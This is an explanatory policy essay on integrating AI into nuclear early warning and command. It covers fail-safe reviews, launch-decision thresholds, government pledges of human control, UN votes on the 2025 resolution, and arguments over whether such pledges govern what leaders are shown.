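A nuclear fail-safe review covers the whole system, including the connections between systems, where individual safeguards can fail. NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* describes such reviews as periodic, comprehensive checks for weaknesses that could lead to accidental or unauthorised nuclear use. Each state can carry out its own review without negotiating with others.

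The United States completed an independent review in 2024, after Congress required the defence secretary to charter one, according to APLN's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*. APLN, an Asia-Pacific network of former officials and experts, and its European counterpart have since held workshops with non-governmental partners in China, India, Pakistan, France and the United Kingdom. These workshops are discussions among experts, whereas a government review would need access to secret systems.

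In September 2026, Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for every nuclear-armed state to conduct a new review that takes account of AI. Williams argued that earlier reviews may have relied on assumptions that no longer hold: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central, and that engineers can test the technology adequately. A new review would need both AI developers and nuclear operators, because developers of advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations and many operators do not understand advanced AI.

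The inquiries after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 are good evidence for such reviews. They led NORAD to stop testing its lines with blank attack warnings, which a careful outsider might have questioned before a faulty chip filled them with false missile counts. A review of AI software could trace one warning from sensor to president and record every point at which the software removes, merges or rewords something. Because a model may change with the next update, reviewers would have to return far more often than they would for a radar or a telephone line. They also need to be independent of the office that bought the software. If the findings stay secret, a review can still make a state safer, but it may not reassure the state's rivals.

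Launch plans are the last safeguard, and they protect against errors that nobody has foreseen. A state that can retaliate after an attack can demand stronger evidence before it acts. If a mistaken launch would be 99 times as bad as waiting, leaders need to be 99 per cent sure that an attack is real before launching. If secure submarines and a protected chain of command cut the harm of waiting by nine tenths, the threshold rises to 99.9 per cent, a level of certainty that a single kind of sensor could hardly provide.

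Giving up prompt launch means accepting that an attack could destroy missiles in their silos, which is a serious risk for a state that has few submarines or whose leaders are vulnerable. A government may be especially reluctant to do so if it fears that a rival's AI can find its mobile launchers. But this safeguard depends less than any of the others on knowing in advance how the software will fail.

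### Pledges of human control

Governments have mostly responded to AI in nuclear weapons by promising to keep people in charge. France, the United Kingdom and the United States made this promise in a working paper dated 29 July 2022 for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) (SIPRI, 2025). The US Congress added a statement of policy to the annual defence act in December 2024. The wording of the main commitments differs in ways that matter for warning.

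| Date | Who | Wording | Does it cover warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | France, UK, US | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | Yes, through "informing" |
| 16 November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| December 2024 | US law | AI should not compromise "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Not explicitly |
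| 1 December 2025 | UN General Assembly | "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems | Yes, if these include early warning |

The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that systems that integrate AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The dangers it lists include malfunction, automation bias, misleading outputs and shorter response times. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

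Mexico proposed the resolution, and the UN General Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The committee vote a month earlier was 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions. *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) lists the eight opponents in committee as Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that all the nuclear weapon states opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, which was not among the eight, presumably abstained in committee.

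France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered also on behalf of the United Kingdom and the United States, says one reason they did not support the resolution was that it did not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. The three governments repeated their own pledge in the same statement. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, according to the United Nations transcript *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Switzerland voted in favour but thought the text mixed general digital risks with those specific to AI and could have explained more fully how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Egypt also supported the resolution but regretted that Mexico had softened the text to win over nuclear-armed states that still refused to back it.

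The United States also objects more broadly to UN rules on AI. It told the committee that a separate resolution on military AI could lead to a "global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links this remark to President Trump's aim of American dominance in AI.

Diplomacy in 2026 produced more statements but little detail. The NPT review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. Earlier drafts included language on AI in nuclear command, which only Russia opposed, but InDepthNews reports that a later draft dropped it.

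US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed, when they met in Shenzhen that month, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement covers far more decisions than the 2024 statement, but "involved" is weaker than "control". Neither government has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

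On 4 December, 75 states that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for those weapons to stay under human control. No nuclear power attended their conference, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*.

### What a human decision does not control

Critics argue that a pledge about who decides on a launch does not govern what that person is shown. A president who sees only a score of 97 per cent, and is not told about a blank radar screen, could make a decision based on a software error without breaking the pledge. Williams writes that it is unclear what meaningful human control would be if leaders rely on AI-generated assessments, or have so little time that they need AI to keep up. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also warns that human control of the final decision may not prevent a disaster, and wants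 decision-makers to have tools for assessing an AI's conclusions.

The focus on launch may also draw attention away from warning. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that researchers and policymakers are so worried about AI firing nuclear weapons that they neglect more realistic threats. Braulio Fausto, a Mexican disarmament diplomat, described one such problem at a forum in New York in November 2026, saying that governments now have to interpret the behaviour of complex software as well as the intentions of other states (Karim, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, 2026).

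This criticism applies fully to the statement by Biden and Xi, but less clearly to the French, British and American pledge, because the pledge covers actions critical to "informing" a decision. It is unclear what that word requires. An officer who forwards a machine's score without checking it is involved in informing the president, much as the Patriot crews were involved in firing. Su and colleagues find that states generally agree on human control but not on how to define it or put it into practice. In an earlier SIPRI paper, from March 2025, Su and two colleagues proposed going beyond the "human in the loop" and setting red lines for the amount and kinds of AI that nuclear systems may contain.

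Defenders of narrow pledges reply that broader ones would be almost impossible to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they would need secret code, training data and sensor recordings to judge a classifier, and its owner could replace it after they left. Even a narrow pledge about launch decisions is hard to check, but it gives governments a simple principle they can all state publicly, and a refusal to state it would be informative.

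They also argue that a wider ban would sacrifice gains in accuracy. Software that removes four fifths of false tracks, or detects that a radar has failed, makes a mistaken launch less likely. Even some people who worry about AI want only a limited ban. NTI's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* supports a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapon systems until the technology is better understood, and recommends open research on low-risk uses and fail-safe protocols. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, would keep people in launch decisions but use language models to help the Pentagon understand how conflicts could escalate. This use is riskier than filtering false tracks because it concerns intentions and the answers are hard to check.

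The objection about accuracy is a convincing argument against banning AI in early warning, but not against rules on how evidence reaches leaders. A government could use the best available classifier and still require its officers to report infrared and radar results separately. Verification matters less for such rules than in most arms control, because a state benefits from guarding against its own software's errors even if its rival does nothing. A government that fears missed attacks more than false alarms might think separate reporting would cause a dangerous delay, and no pledge so far would require it to adopt such a rule.
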